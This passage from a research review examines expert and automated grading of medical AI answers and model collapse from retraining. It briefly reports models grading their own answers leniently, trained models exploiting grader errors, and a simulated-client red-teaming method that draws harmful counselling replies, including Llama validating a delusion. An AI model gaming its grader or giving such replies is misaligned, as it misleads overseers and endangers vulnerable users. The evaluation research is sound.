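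Physicians may not need to edit the criteria for every question. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to condense recurring criteria into 119 general principles. One is that a reply about a possible emergency should stay calm and give the next steps in order. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write new criteria for the same 7,034 questions. The model trained on these scored 51.1 on HealthBench, about the same as with the edited criteria. Adding 16,872 more questions raised this to 52.9, and the safety and ethics score to 87.2. If other teams find the same, a developer's experts could focus on general principles and on the questions for which those principles work badly.

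The other direct comparison is much weaker. In *LLM4Sweat*, Lin and Wei-Kocsis (2025) trained two small models to answer questions about hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating). They trained one version of each model on 180 invented cases and another on the same cases plus 40 answers that had passed "expert evaluation". On a test of 80 multiple-choice questions, adding those answers raised the smaller model's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.5% and the larger one's from 82.5% to 90.0%.

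In this experiment, however, a language model took the place of the specialists. Lin and Wei-Kocsis plan to involve dermatologists and psychologists later. The gains amount to only five and six more correct answers, which could be due to chance. The version with review also had 22% more training examples, so it might have improved even if nobody had checked them. A fairer test would have added 40 unchecked answers to the other version's training data. GPT-5 had also based the 180 invented cases on the test questions, which probably raised the scores of both versions. The study is a reasonable demonstration of how to build a review loop, but it provides no evidence about human experts.

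### Which route works best?

Few studies have tried several methods on the same data. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) tried several on more than 8,000 fertility treatment records from a Chinese hospital. They first fine-tuned a model on the records, then either trained it further with DPO or GRPO, or added clinical guidance to the prompt. They measured accuracy by how often the model's decisions matched those in the records.

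Average accuracy varied little, from 75.0% with guidance in the prompt to 77.1% with GRPO. Fine-tuning alone reached 76.7%. DPO lowered exact matches on the initial diagnosis from 16.1% to 4.6%, while GRPO raised them to 20.3%.

Doctors then read 100 cases without knowing who had written each treatment plan. They chose the fine-tuned model's plan as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the original doctor's 22.7%. They also gave the fine-tuned model slightly higher scores for reasoning and feasibility, although it made things up somewhat more often (18.6% against 15.0%). Liu and colleagues see a conflict between accuracy and what clinicians value. That conflict may come partly from how they measured accuracy, because they treated the original doctors' plans as the correct answers and the reviewers liked those plans least. The GRPO model may have scored higher on accuracy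 because it matched those plans more closely.

This result suggests that experts should judge the finished model as well as supply its training data. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is the best route in general, because the records were ordinary hospital decisions rather than model answers that experts had approved, and treatment plans differ from replies to patients.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

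OpenAI's mental health update is the best-known case of expert review in a widely used product. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from the updated GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations. OpenAI reports these reductions in undesired answers:

| Subject | Reduction compared with GPT-4o | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
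| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 |

These are relative figures. If GPT-4o had given 50 undesired answers in 100 conversations about suicide, the new model would have given 24. The improvement is large, and clinicians judged the answers, but the comparison can't show what caused it because GPT-4o and GPT-5 are different models. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the mental health work.

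OpenAI also compared two versions of GPT-5 with automated tests. Compliance with the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91% on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on those about emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3 and compares it with the August 15 version. Because both versions are GPT-5, the change from GPT-4o can't explain the gains. But a program did the grading, and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

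OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, reviewed them with outside experts, and trained the model further. The clinicians wrote, rated and analysed answers, and gave general advice. OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. Those product changes could have affected its estimate that undesired answers in real use fell by 65% to 80%, but they probably didn't affect the clinicians' ratings.

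To find out what the approved answers contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same version of GPT-5 once with them and once without, and have clinicians grade both models. That test would still miss part of the experts' influence, because both models would follow guides that experts helped check.

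## Can an automated grader stand in for the experts?

When the criteria are clear and narrow, an automated grader can agree with specialists about as well as they agree with each other. There is much less evidence that graders catch the rare dangerous answer, and they tend to score empathy too generously.

Developers use automated graders because training needs more grades than people can give. If a developer samples eight answers to each of ClinAlign's 7,034 questions and marks every answer on only seven criteria, one pass through the questions takes about 394,000 decisions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) paid $236.69 for 129,770 grading requests, about a fifth of a cent each, and had the results within a day. At that price, the 394,000 decisions would cost about $720, while a physician taking one minute for each would need more than 6,500 hours.

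### Checking a grader against experts

To check an automated grader, researchers have experts mark a sample of answers, run the grader on the same sample, and compare the results. They also need to know how well the experts agree with one another, since a grader can't agree with both physicians when they disagree.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful test of an automated grader. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the criteria marked answers to 159 questions, without seeing each other's marks or the grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The grader passed if it scored no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is lenient, because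 a smaller sample widens the interval and makes passing easier.

Many teams involve few or no human experts in checking their automated graders. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 health studies that used automated graders. Thirteen involved no experts in checking the grader, and 21 involved one to four.

For yes-or-no criteria, researchers often report macro F1. They first calculate an F1 score for each verdict:

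F1 = 2 × (times both gave the verdict) ÷ (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and 20 as not met. Two graders each agree with the physician on 80 criteria, but one does so by marking every criterion as met.

| | Marks everything as met | Uses both verdicts |
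|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 80 | 66 |
| Both say "not met" | 0 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.58 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Unlike raw agreement, macro F1 shows when a grader is useless. However, it weights all criteria equally, so a grader that overlooks a missing question about suicide is penalized no more than one that overlooks a missing disclaimer.

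### How close graders come to physicians

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians on HealthBench, within the physicians' own range of 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score. It also points out that easy cases dominate the average, so 0.709 doesn't show how well the grader performs on cases where physicians disagree.

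Two later checks on HealthBench data are less favourable. Hisada and colleagues tested graders on 52 of the English conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians compared with each other scored 0.728. Han and Kim had five newer models vote on each criterion. The vote's macro F1 was 0.68 with the criteria as written but 0.62 with HealthBench's official grading prompt. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

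Comparing a grader with a panel's agreed verdict can make the grader look better than it is, as happened with Gemini in the empathy study. Philipp and colleagues addressed this by comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Of the nine automated graders, the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel, and the worst reached 0.327. The questions came from exam flashcards with short factual answers, which are easier to mark than advice to a distressed patient.

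Five of those graders had also written some of the answers. Four of them marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more generously than unrelated graders did, which is a good reason not to let a model approve its own training data.

*ClinConsensus* has the largest comparison. A group of 90 mostly junior physicians and a group of 45 mostly senior ones separately marked 11 models' answers to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, each group made 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772.

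| Grader | Macro F1 with junior group | Macro F1 with senior group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The trained grader agreed with each group more than the two groups agreed with each other. The researchers trained it without any of the 11 models' answers, but apparently on the same 250 cases. It may have learned how physicians apply those particular criteria, and could do worse on new cases.

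GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. The test's published scores come from GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.2's 52.1% would probably be higher if physicians graded the answers. On the full test, GPT-5.1 and the trained grader shared four of their top five models. A strict grader can still be useful for comparing models, but a pass mark that suits physicians' scores would reject too many answers if applied to GPT-5.1's scores.

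### The psychosis study

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested automated graders on replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. They turned 16 published case descriptions into first-person messages and sent each one to four chatbots. Two people marked the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, and settled their differences by discussion.

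Kappa with these agreed verdicts was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

The two human raters had no clinical training or professional experience with psychosis, although the paper's title includes the words "Clinically-Validated". Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, and Reese and colleagues name clinically trained raters as a goal for future work. The study shows that automated graders can largely reproduce the verdicts of non-clinicians guided by clinicians, but it is still unknown whether the graders would match psychiatrists.

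Agreement also depended heavily on the question. The three graders' majority vote almost always matched the human verdict on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but agreement was poor on whether it embellished a delusion (0.34). For example, when a user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their magical powers, Meta's Llama advised them to build a protective barrier. The overall kappa gives developers little assurance that the graders could catch subtler replies of this kind. With only 64 replies, though, a few different verdicts could change the figure for a single question considerably.

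### Ranking, calibration and leniency

An automated grader can rank models correctly and still score them all too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) measured ranking errors and inflated scores separately. Three experts with psychiatric training rated 10,000 answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and four language models rated the same answers.

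The table gives the range across the four graders for four of the qualities. Ranking is an intraclass correlation that ignores a constant difference in scores. Calibration is a stricter version that also requires the scores to match. Leniency is the grader's average score minus the experts'.

| Quality | Ranking | Calibration | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
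| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

If a grader is consistently lenient, a developer could subtract the excess from its scores. This might make the empathy scores usable for comparing models, since every grader scored empathy more than half a point higher than the experts did. It would not help with safety, because the graders and the experts disagreed about which models were safer. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models shown in the results all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, and this narrow range probably lowered the correlations.

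These figures don't measure agreement on single answers. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating agreement, so each correlation is based on nine averages. A grader could misjudge many individual answers and still get the averages right. The experts also took only 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten answers on all seven qualities, so their own ratings may contain many mistakes.

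In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with experts on individual conversations. A simulated client tries to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot acting as a counsellor, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether the result is harmful. Two experts judged 100 of these dialogues. The grader agreed with one 86.8% of the time and with the other 80.0%, which Lee and colleagues call strong alignment, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 and 0.39.

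The counts behind this gap follow from the published percentages. The first expert gave a clear verdict on 91 dialogues and considered 82 of them harmful. A program that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini flagged 75 of those 82 dialogues, and 63 of the 67 that the second expert considered harmful. But it also flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the second did.

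The system keeps revising its attack until the grader reports harm or attempts run out, so it collects false alarms along with real failures. The chatbots' reported failure rates of 91% to nearly 100% may therefore be too high. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the chatbot.

### When graders agree with each other

Graders may disagree because a rubric is vague. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether rewriting the rubric would reduce disagreement. Five graders marked a sample of answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human grades.

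On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement changed detectably after correction for multiple testing, though the rewriting affected only 5 of 34 criteria and 15% of the decisions.

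The likely explanation is that an unclear criterion has several possible meanings, and the rewriting made the graders agree on one that the human experts did not necessarily intend. Graders' disagreements can still help a developer find unclear criteria, as long as experts decide what those criteria should mean.

Some errors come from the way a criterion is worded. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. The cheerful-comment criterion in the invented patient's rubric could lead to the same mistake, because "met" there means that the answer has a fault.

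When a company discontinues a validated grader, the replacement has to be validated too. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) replaced two discontinued graders with newer models from the same companies and had them score identical answers. Scores fell on nearly every quality, most of all on empathy and active listening. A developer who changed graders between two rounds of training could mistake such a drop for a decline in the model being trained. The developer could detect the shift by keeping a set of expert-graded answers and running each new grader on it.

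### Rare dangerous answers

A grader trained to match experts also learns the errors the experts share, and a model trained against that grader may learn to exploit them. If every physician on a panel overlooked the invented woman's remark about her baby, a grader that passed the draft would be counted as accurate because it agreed with the panel.

High average agreement can also hide a grader's failures on rare events. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. A grader that approves all ten but otherwise agrees with the experts has 99% raw agreement. Macro F1 would reveal this failure if "dangerous" were a separate verdict, but not if the ten were marked "not met" along with hundreds of minor omissions.

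Even a grader that caught all ten dangerous answers could have a true miss rate as high as 26%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the grader would have to catch every one of about 300 dangerous answers. Experts would need to read about 30,000 randomly sampled answers to find that many, which would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each. Collecting dangerous answers on purpose would take far less expert time, although invented ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

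### Sharing the work

The sensible compromise is to have automated graders sort all the answers and experts decide the uncertain and high-risk ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, also concludes that automated graders should complement experts, not replace them. The evidence for this division is indirect, since none of the studies above compared it with having experts grade everything.

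Automated graders are weakest at identifying uncertain cases. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Predicting disagreement from the text is also difficult. In the HealthBench data, a numerical representation of the full text scored 0.485, no better than guessing and worse than the 0.58 from simple features. An earlier system reached 0.78 on photographs of diabetic eye disease, so the approach may suit images better than conversations.

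Selecting cases by risk is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a grader's ability to recognise its own limits. Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous. Having one expert read each answer would take 667 hours and cost about $86,700. If a grader sends 1,500 answers to experts, and they also check 200 of the rest at random, the cost falls to about $14,700. But if the grader catches 92 of the 100 dangerous answers, roughly the rate in MHSafeEval, eight remain among the 8,500 it didn't send to experts. The random check has only a 17% chance of finding any of them.

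The developer could also send experts every conversation that mentions suicide, but that would miss the invented woman's message, which looks like a question about ibuprofen. To catch it, the grader would have to screen patients' messages as well as the answers, and flag any possible sign of danger. Many of those flags would be false alarms, and an expert would spend a few minutes on each.

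## Does expert approval make it safe to retrain a model on its own answers?

Expert approval makes it safer to retrain a model on its own answers, but not completely safe. A model repeatedly trained on its own unreviewed answers loses rare content and accumulates errors. Reviewers can prevent much of this decay by rejecting bad answers. But each round also moves the model towards whatever those reviewers tend to accept, including their mistakes, and makes good but unfamiliar answers rarer. Keeping human-written data in the training set limits both problems. Most of the evidence comes from simple mathematical models and small neural networks, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

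### How rare answers disappear

Model collapse can begin with an unlucky sample. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers mentions a rare but dangerous drug reaction, and the developer trains the next version on 1,000 of the model's answers. The chance that none of them mentions the reaction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, neither the next version nor any later one has an example to learn from. The reaction could also appear twice by chance, which would double its share. But a share that keeps fluctuating will eventually reach either zero or 100%, and a rare kind of answer is much more likely to reach zero.

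*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. It also shows that sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Even if every version copied its training data perfectly, all but one kind of answer would eventually vanish, and a kind that started with a 1% share would have a 99% chance of being lost. Real models add errors because they are too simple to represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible fit.

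The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 34 is about equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely words. The model had a perplexity of 34 after training on real text, and nine rounds of training on generated text raised this by roughly 20 to 28 points. The ninth version continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each round also included a random 10% of the original text.

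These results apply when a developer discards most or all of the old data and trains on the newest output. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses found that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions, and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

### Medical records without review

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to medical text when models are trained on generated records. They first trained a model on real records and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the generated records, and repeated this for four rounds. Because every round started from the same original model, the decline they observed must have come from the training data rather than from repeatedly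 retraining one model.

In the main experiments, nobody checked the generated records between rounds, and no program filtered them. The study shows what can happen without an expert review loop, but not whether a loop would fail in the same way.

The table gives the results for a collection of 790 clinical notes.

| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Model's perplexity on real notes |
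|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Round 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Round 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Round 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Round 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The first round removed almost 30% of the medical terms but only 4% of the words, so a developer who watched only the overall vocabulary would have noticed the damage late. In another test on chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth round, but common findings such as pneumonia remained.

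A larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B, deteriorated in a different way. Its vocabulary more than tripled over four rounds of training on eye clinic notes, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma appeared 78.5% less often.

The test closest to patient advice used instructions for people leaving intensive care. Useful content, such as how to take medication, when to return for a check-up and which symptoms need urgent help, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words, while polite filler increased.

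He and colleagues also trained a model to write reports from X-ray images. It was trained on the same 9,781 real images in every round, and only the reports were generated. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients with a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the end, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

The exact size of this decline is uncertain because the researchers detected findings by keyword search and some of their figures conflict. In one place, the model's detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the model reports a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images. The loss of variety is much clearer because it appears in every kind of text they tested. The one exception is Qwen's vocabulary, which grew, but that growth is misleading.

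### What the physicians' edits show

Two physicians edited 100 generated hospital discharge summaries until they were fit to use, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% after one round of training on generated summaries, and an average of 87.6% after two or three rounds.

In the study by He and colleagues, the physicians noticed the decline and rewrote nearly everything. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that human review fails in practice because fluent but unsafe text can slip past a hurried reader, and they did not test hurried review. They also never used the edited summaries for training, so the study doesn't show whether correcting the text between rounds would have prevented the collapse.

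The study tested three remedies that need no reviewers, using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 5,000 X-ray reports per round. The table shows perplexity on real reports after four rounds. The starting model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Generated reports only | 211.5 |
| Generated reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
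| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Adding more generated text made the model worse at predicting real medical text, while replacing a quarter of the generated text with real reports prevented most of this damage. But the model's own reports remained extremely repetitive. With 25% real data, they used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 without any real data. A model can therefore remain fairly good at predicting real medical text while writing almost the same report every time.

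An automated filter helped a little. It kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual reports when choosing which real ones to add. With 25% real data, the vocabulary rose from 43 words to 93, but perplexity barely changed, at 8.1. The researchers changed both things at once, so the gain may have come from the unusual real reports rather than from filtering the generated ones.

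### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier, either a person or a program, that accepts or rejects each generated answer before training, without giving reasons or corrections. They find that filtering reduces random error, but that repeated rounds pull the model towards the verifier's own beliefs.

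Their mathematical model is linear regression, in which an answer is a number, y, that depends on the features of a question, x:

y = x·t + random noise

Here t is the list of true values that the model tries to learn. The verifier has its own idea of those values, centred on c, and accepts an answer if it is close enough to what c would predict:

|y − x·c| ≤ r × ‖x‖ + s

A smaller radius r makes the verifier stricter. ‖x‖ is the size of the list x, and s allows for ordinary noise. The distance between c and t is the verifier's bias. In each round, the model generates answers, the verifier filters them, and the developer re-estimates the values from only the accepted answers.

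Suppose the model's estimate is below c, the value the verifier considers correct. The verifier then rejects more of the model's low answers than its high ones, so the accepted answers have a higher average than all the model's answers together. Training on the accepted answers therefore raises the model's estimate. The estimate stops rising only when it reaches c, where the verifier rejects low and high answers equally.

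Yi and colleagues prove that the model's estimate after k rounds, mₖ, satisfies this bound:

E‖mₖ − c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × E‖m₀ − c‖² + p × σ² × Σ [ρ^(2(k − j) − 1) ÷ nⱼ]

The sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1, and the symbols have these meanings:

- E‖mₖ − c‖² is the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's centre after k rounds, and m₀ is the estimate from the original real data.
- ρ is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how fast the starting distance shrinks, and stricter checking makes it smaller.
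- p is how many values the model has to learn, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the answers.
- nⱼ is the number of accepted answers per value in round j. The whole second term is the random error from training on a limited number of answers, and it fades if that number keeps growing.

The bound doesn't include the true values, t. With enough accepted answers, the model converges to c whether or not c is correct, and stricter checking only makes it converge faster.

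A single round can still make the model more accurate. The original estimate contains random error because it comes from limited data. Filtering removes some of that error but adds some of the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues show that the round helps when it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

### An example with slightly biased reviewers

Suppose a single number describes how urgently a model tells people to seek care. The right level is 0, negative numbers are too relaxed, and positive numbers are too alarmist. The model starts at −0.4. The reviewers are a little too cautious, with their centre at 0.3. If each round halves the model's distance from the reviewers, and there are enough approved answers to ignore random error, the model moves like this:

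| Round | Distance from reviewers' centre | Model's level | Error (distance from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| Many | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first round removes most of the error because the truth lies between the model and the reviewers. The next two rounds undo almost half of that gain. The reviewers apply the same standard throughout and would approve more of the model's answers each time, so a developer who measured only the approval rate would see steady progress.

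In this example, the model still ends up slightly better than it began. A model that started at −0.2 would improve to 0.05 after one round, but by the third round its error would be about 0.24, which is worse than at the start. Reviewers can therefore make a model worse if it is already closer to the truth than they are.

The result can be more extreme if reviewers reject errors on only one side. Yi and colleagues analyse a verifier that rejects numbers above a limit but accepts anything below it, and prove that the model's estimate eventually falls below any given level. The medical equivalent would be reviewers who reject answers for sending too few people to hospital but never for sending too many. Real advice can't become infinitely cautious, but such reviews would not stop it from becoming too cautious.

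### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on neural networks. They trained a small model to draw handwritten digits using 500 real images. In each round of retraining, a program that had learned to distinguish real digits from generated ones kept the most realistic 10% of the model's images. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.17 on a measure of how much its images differed from real ones, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly.

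The strongest filter worked so well because it was trained on all 60,000 real images, while the model was trained on 500. The filter's yes-or-no decisions passed some of that extra knowledge on to the model. With weaker filters, which were trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or got worse. When the model was also trained on all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented severe collapse.

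In a longer run, whether the model improved depended on the measure. It kept producing sharper digits, which is what the filter selected for, but a measure of how well it accounted for real digits improved for only about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened.

The language test used SmolLM2-135M, a small model that the researchers trained to summarise news articles. In each round, they kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Scores rose at first and levelled off within 15 rounds. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around the starting level and did not collapse.

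This verifier could compare every summary with a reference, which reviewers of medical answers cannot do. The test supports the claim that filtering can improve a language model over several rounds. It is weaker evidence about biased reviewers, because the filter and the final score both used the same kind of word overlap.

### How good answers become rare

An accurate panel can still reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose 20% of the answers ask the patient a question before giving advice, 80% give advice immediately, and both approaches are correct. Reviewers approve 90% of the answers that give advice immediately but only 60% of those that ask first, which are less familiar to them. The developer then trains the next version on the approved answers, of which only about 14% ask a question first.

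Of every 100 answers, reviewers approve 12 of the unfamiliar kind and 72 of the usual kind. The unfamiliar kind therefore makes up 12 of 84 approved answers, or 14.3%. If the new model reproduces those shares and the reviewers keep the same habits, the decline continues:

| Round | Share of the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% |

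After ten rounds, this kind of answer would make up about 0.4% of all answers, and sampling error could then remove it altogether. Reviewers approved it more often than not in every round, and none of them decided to eliminate it.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people see several generated items and choose one, with better-liked items more likely to win. If they choose from a very large number of items, the effect of one round is:

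new share = old share × (appeal of this kind ÷ average appeal)

Putting approval rates in place of appeal gives the first row of the example: 20% × (0.60 ÷ 0.84) = 14.3%.

Over many rounds, the average appeal of the answers rises to the highest level the original model could produce, and less appealing answers disappear. Kinds of answers that people like equally keep their relative shares, so the process doesn't have to end in a single answer. But even a small, steady difference in approval eventually removes the less popular kind.

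Ferbach and colleagues also show that, in this setting, repeated selection has the same effect as a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original version. Each extra round of selection has the effect of weakening that penalty, so a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes on approved answers may be optimising quite strongly for approval, even without using reinforcement learning.

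One test of the theory used a model that generates small pictures in ten categories, such as planes and cats. When the selection favoured planes, they came to dominate its output within ten rounds of retraining. Another test favoured the pictures that a program could classify most confidently, whatever their category. The mix of categories still became steadily more uneven, because some are easier to recognise. Reviewers of medical answers could have a similar effect if they find some kinds of good answer easier to check.

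The two theories describe different kinds of loss. Yi and colleagues measure how far a model is from the truth, while Ferbach and colleagues consider only preferences, with no measure of truth. In both theories, repeated approval brings the model closer to the reviewers' judgement, which is useful only as far as that judgement is right.

### Keeping human-written data

Human-written data can limit how far a model drifts because reviewers' preferences do not change that data. In the variety example, if half of each round's training data came from the original mix, the unfamiliar kind would level off at about 15% instead of vanishing. If a quarter did, it would level off at about 10%.

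Including human-written answers in each round's data also limits bias. In the urgency example, suppose half the data came from human-written answers centred on the right level, and the model settled midway between the two sources. Its error would level off at 0.1 instead of 0.3. This works only if the human-written answers are good, and they may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol rated fewer than half of the online doctors' replies described earlier as reasonably safe.

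Ferbach and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures. When two thirds of the training data were real, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average appeal still rose before levelling off. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, provided the selected items are a small enough part of the training set. When people choose the best of four, for example, that part must be less than a quarter. A model may still be stable with a larger share, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

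A small amount of real data may not be enough to counter a strong bias. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested selection by people who deliberately try to mislead the model, again using pictures. Real data brought the output closer to the original mix, but a limited amount failed to protect the model. A preference shared by all clinicians would also push the model in the same direction every round, even though they aren't trying to mislead it.

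### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Developers can also keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) is the best-known study of this approach. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that several studies found the approach keeps errors within a fixed limit.

An error within a limit can still be large. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) calculated the error in estimating an average from a growing, unfiltered collection of real and generated data. If only the first batch is real, the expected squared error rises to about 1.64 times its starting value (exactly π² ÷ 6) and levels off. Using only the real data would give a smaller error, because the generated data contain no new information about the truth.

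If at least half of every new batch is real, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, as it would be with purely real data. If more than half is generated, the error falls more slowly. At 75% generated data, 100 rounds reduce the squared error to about 27% of its starting value, compared with 1% when all the data is real. For tasks that sort items into categories, Amin and colleagues show that ordinary training can stop improving altogether once more than half of each new batch is generated. Other training methods can avoid this in theory, but they may take too much computing to be practical.

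Accumulating data doesn't by itself correct for reviewers' bias either. Suppose the developer in the urgency example keeps the original data and every approved batch, all of equal size. The model then shifts more slowly, passing the right level in the sixth round and reaching about 0.06 after ten rounds and 0.16 after thirty. But it still approaches 0.3, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. To prevent this, the developer has to maintain the share of independent human-written data, either by adding more or by giving the old data extra weight in training.

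### Choosing better verifiers

The most direct remedy for biased approval is a verifier whose judgments are centred closer to the truth. In the theory by Yi and colleagues, an unbiased verifier leads the model to the right values as long as the number of accepted answers keeps growing. For medical answers, this could mean adding specialists who notice what the current panel misses, rather than more reviewers who miss the same things.

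Making the same reviewers stricter is less reliable. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that measures every error exactly. Even then, stricter checking did not always make the trained model more accurate, because it left fewer and less varied examples to learn from. When training updated only part of the model, a common way to reduce computation, the model's error first fell and then rose as checking became stricter.

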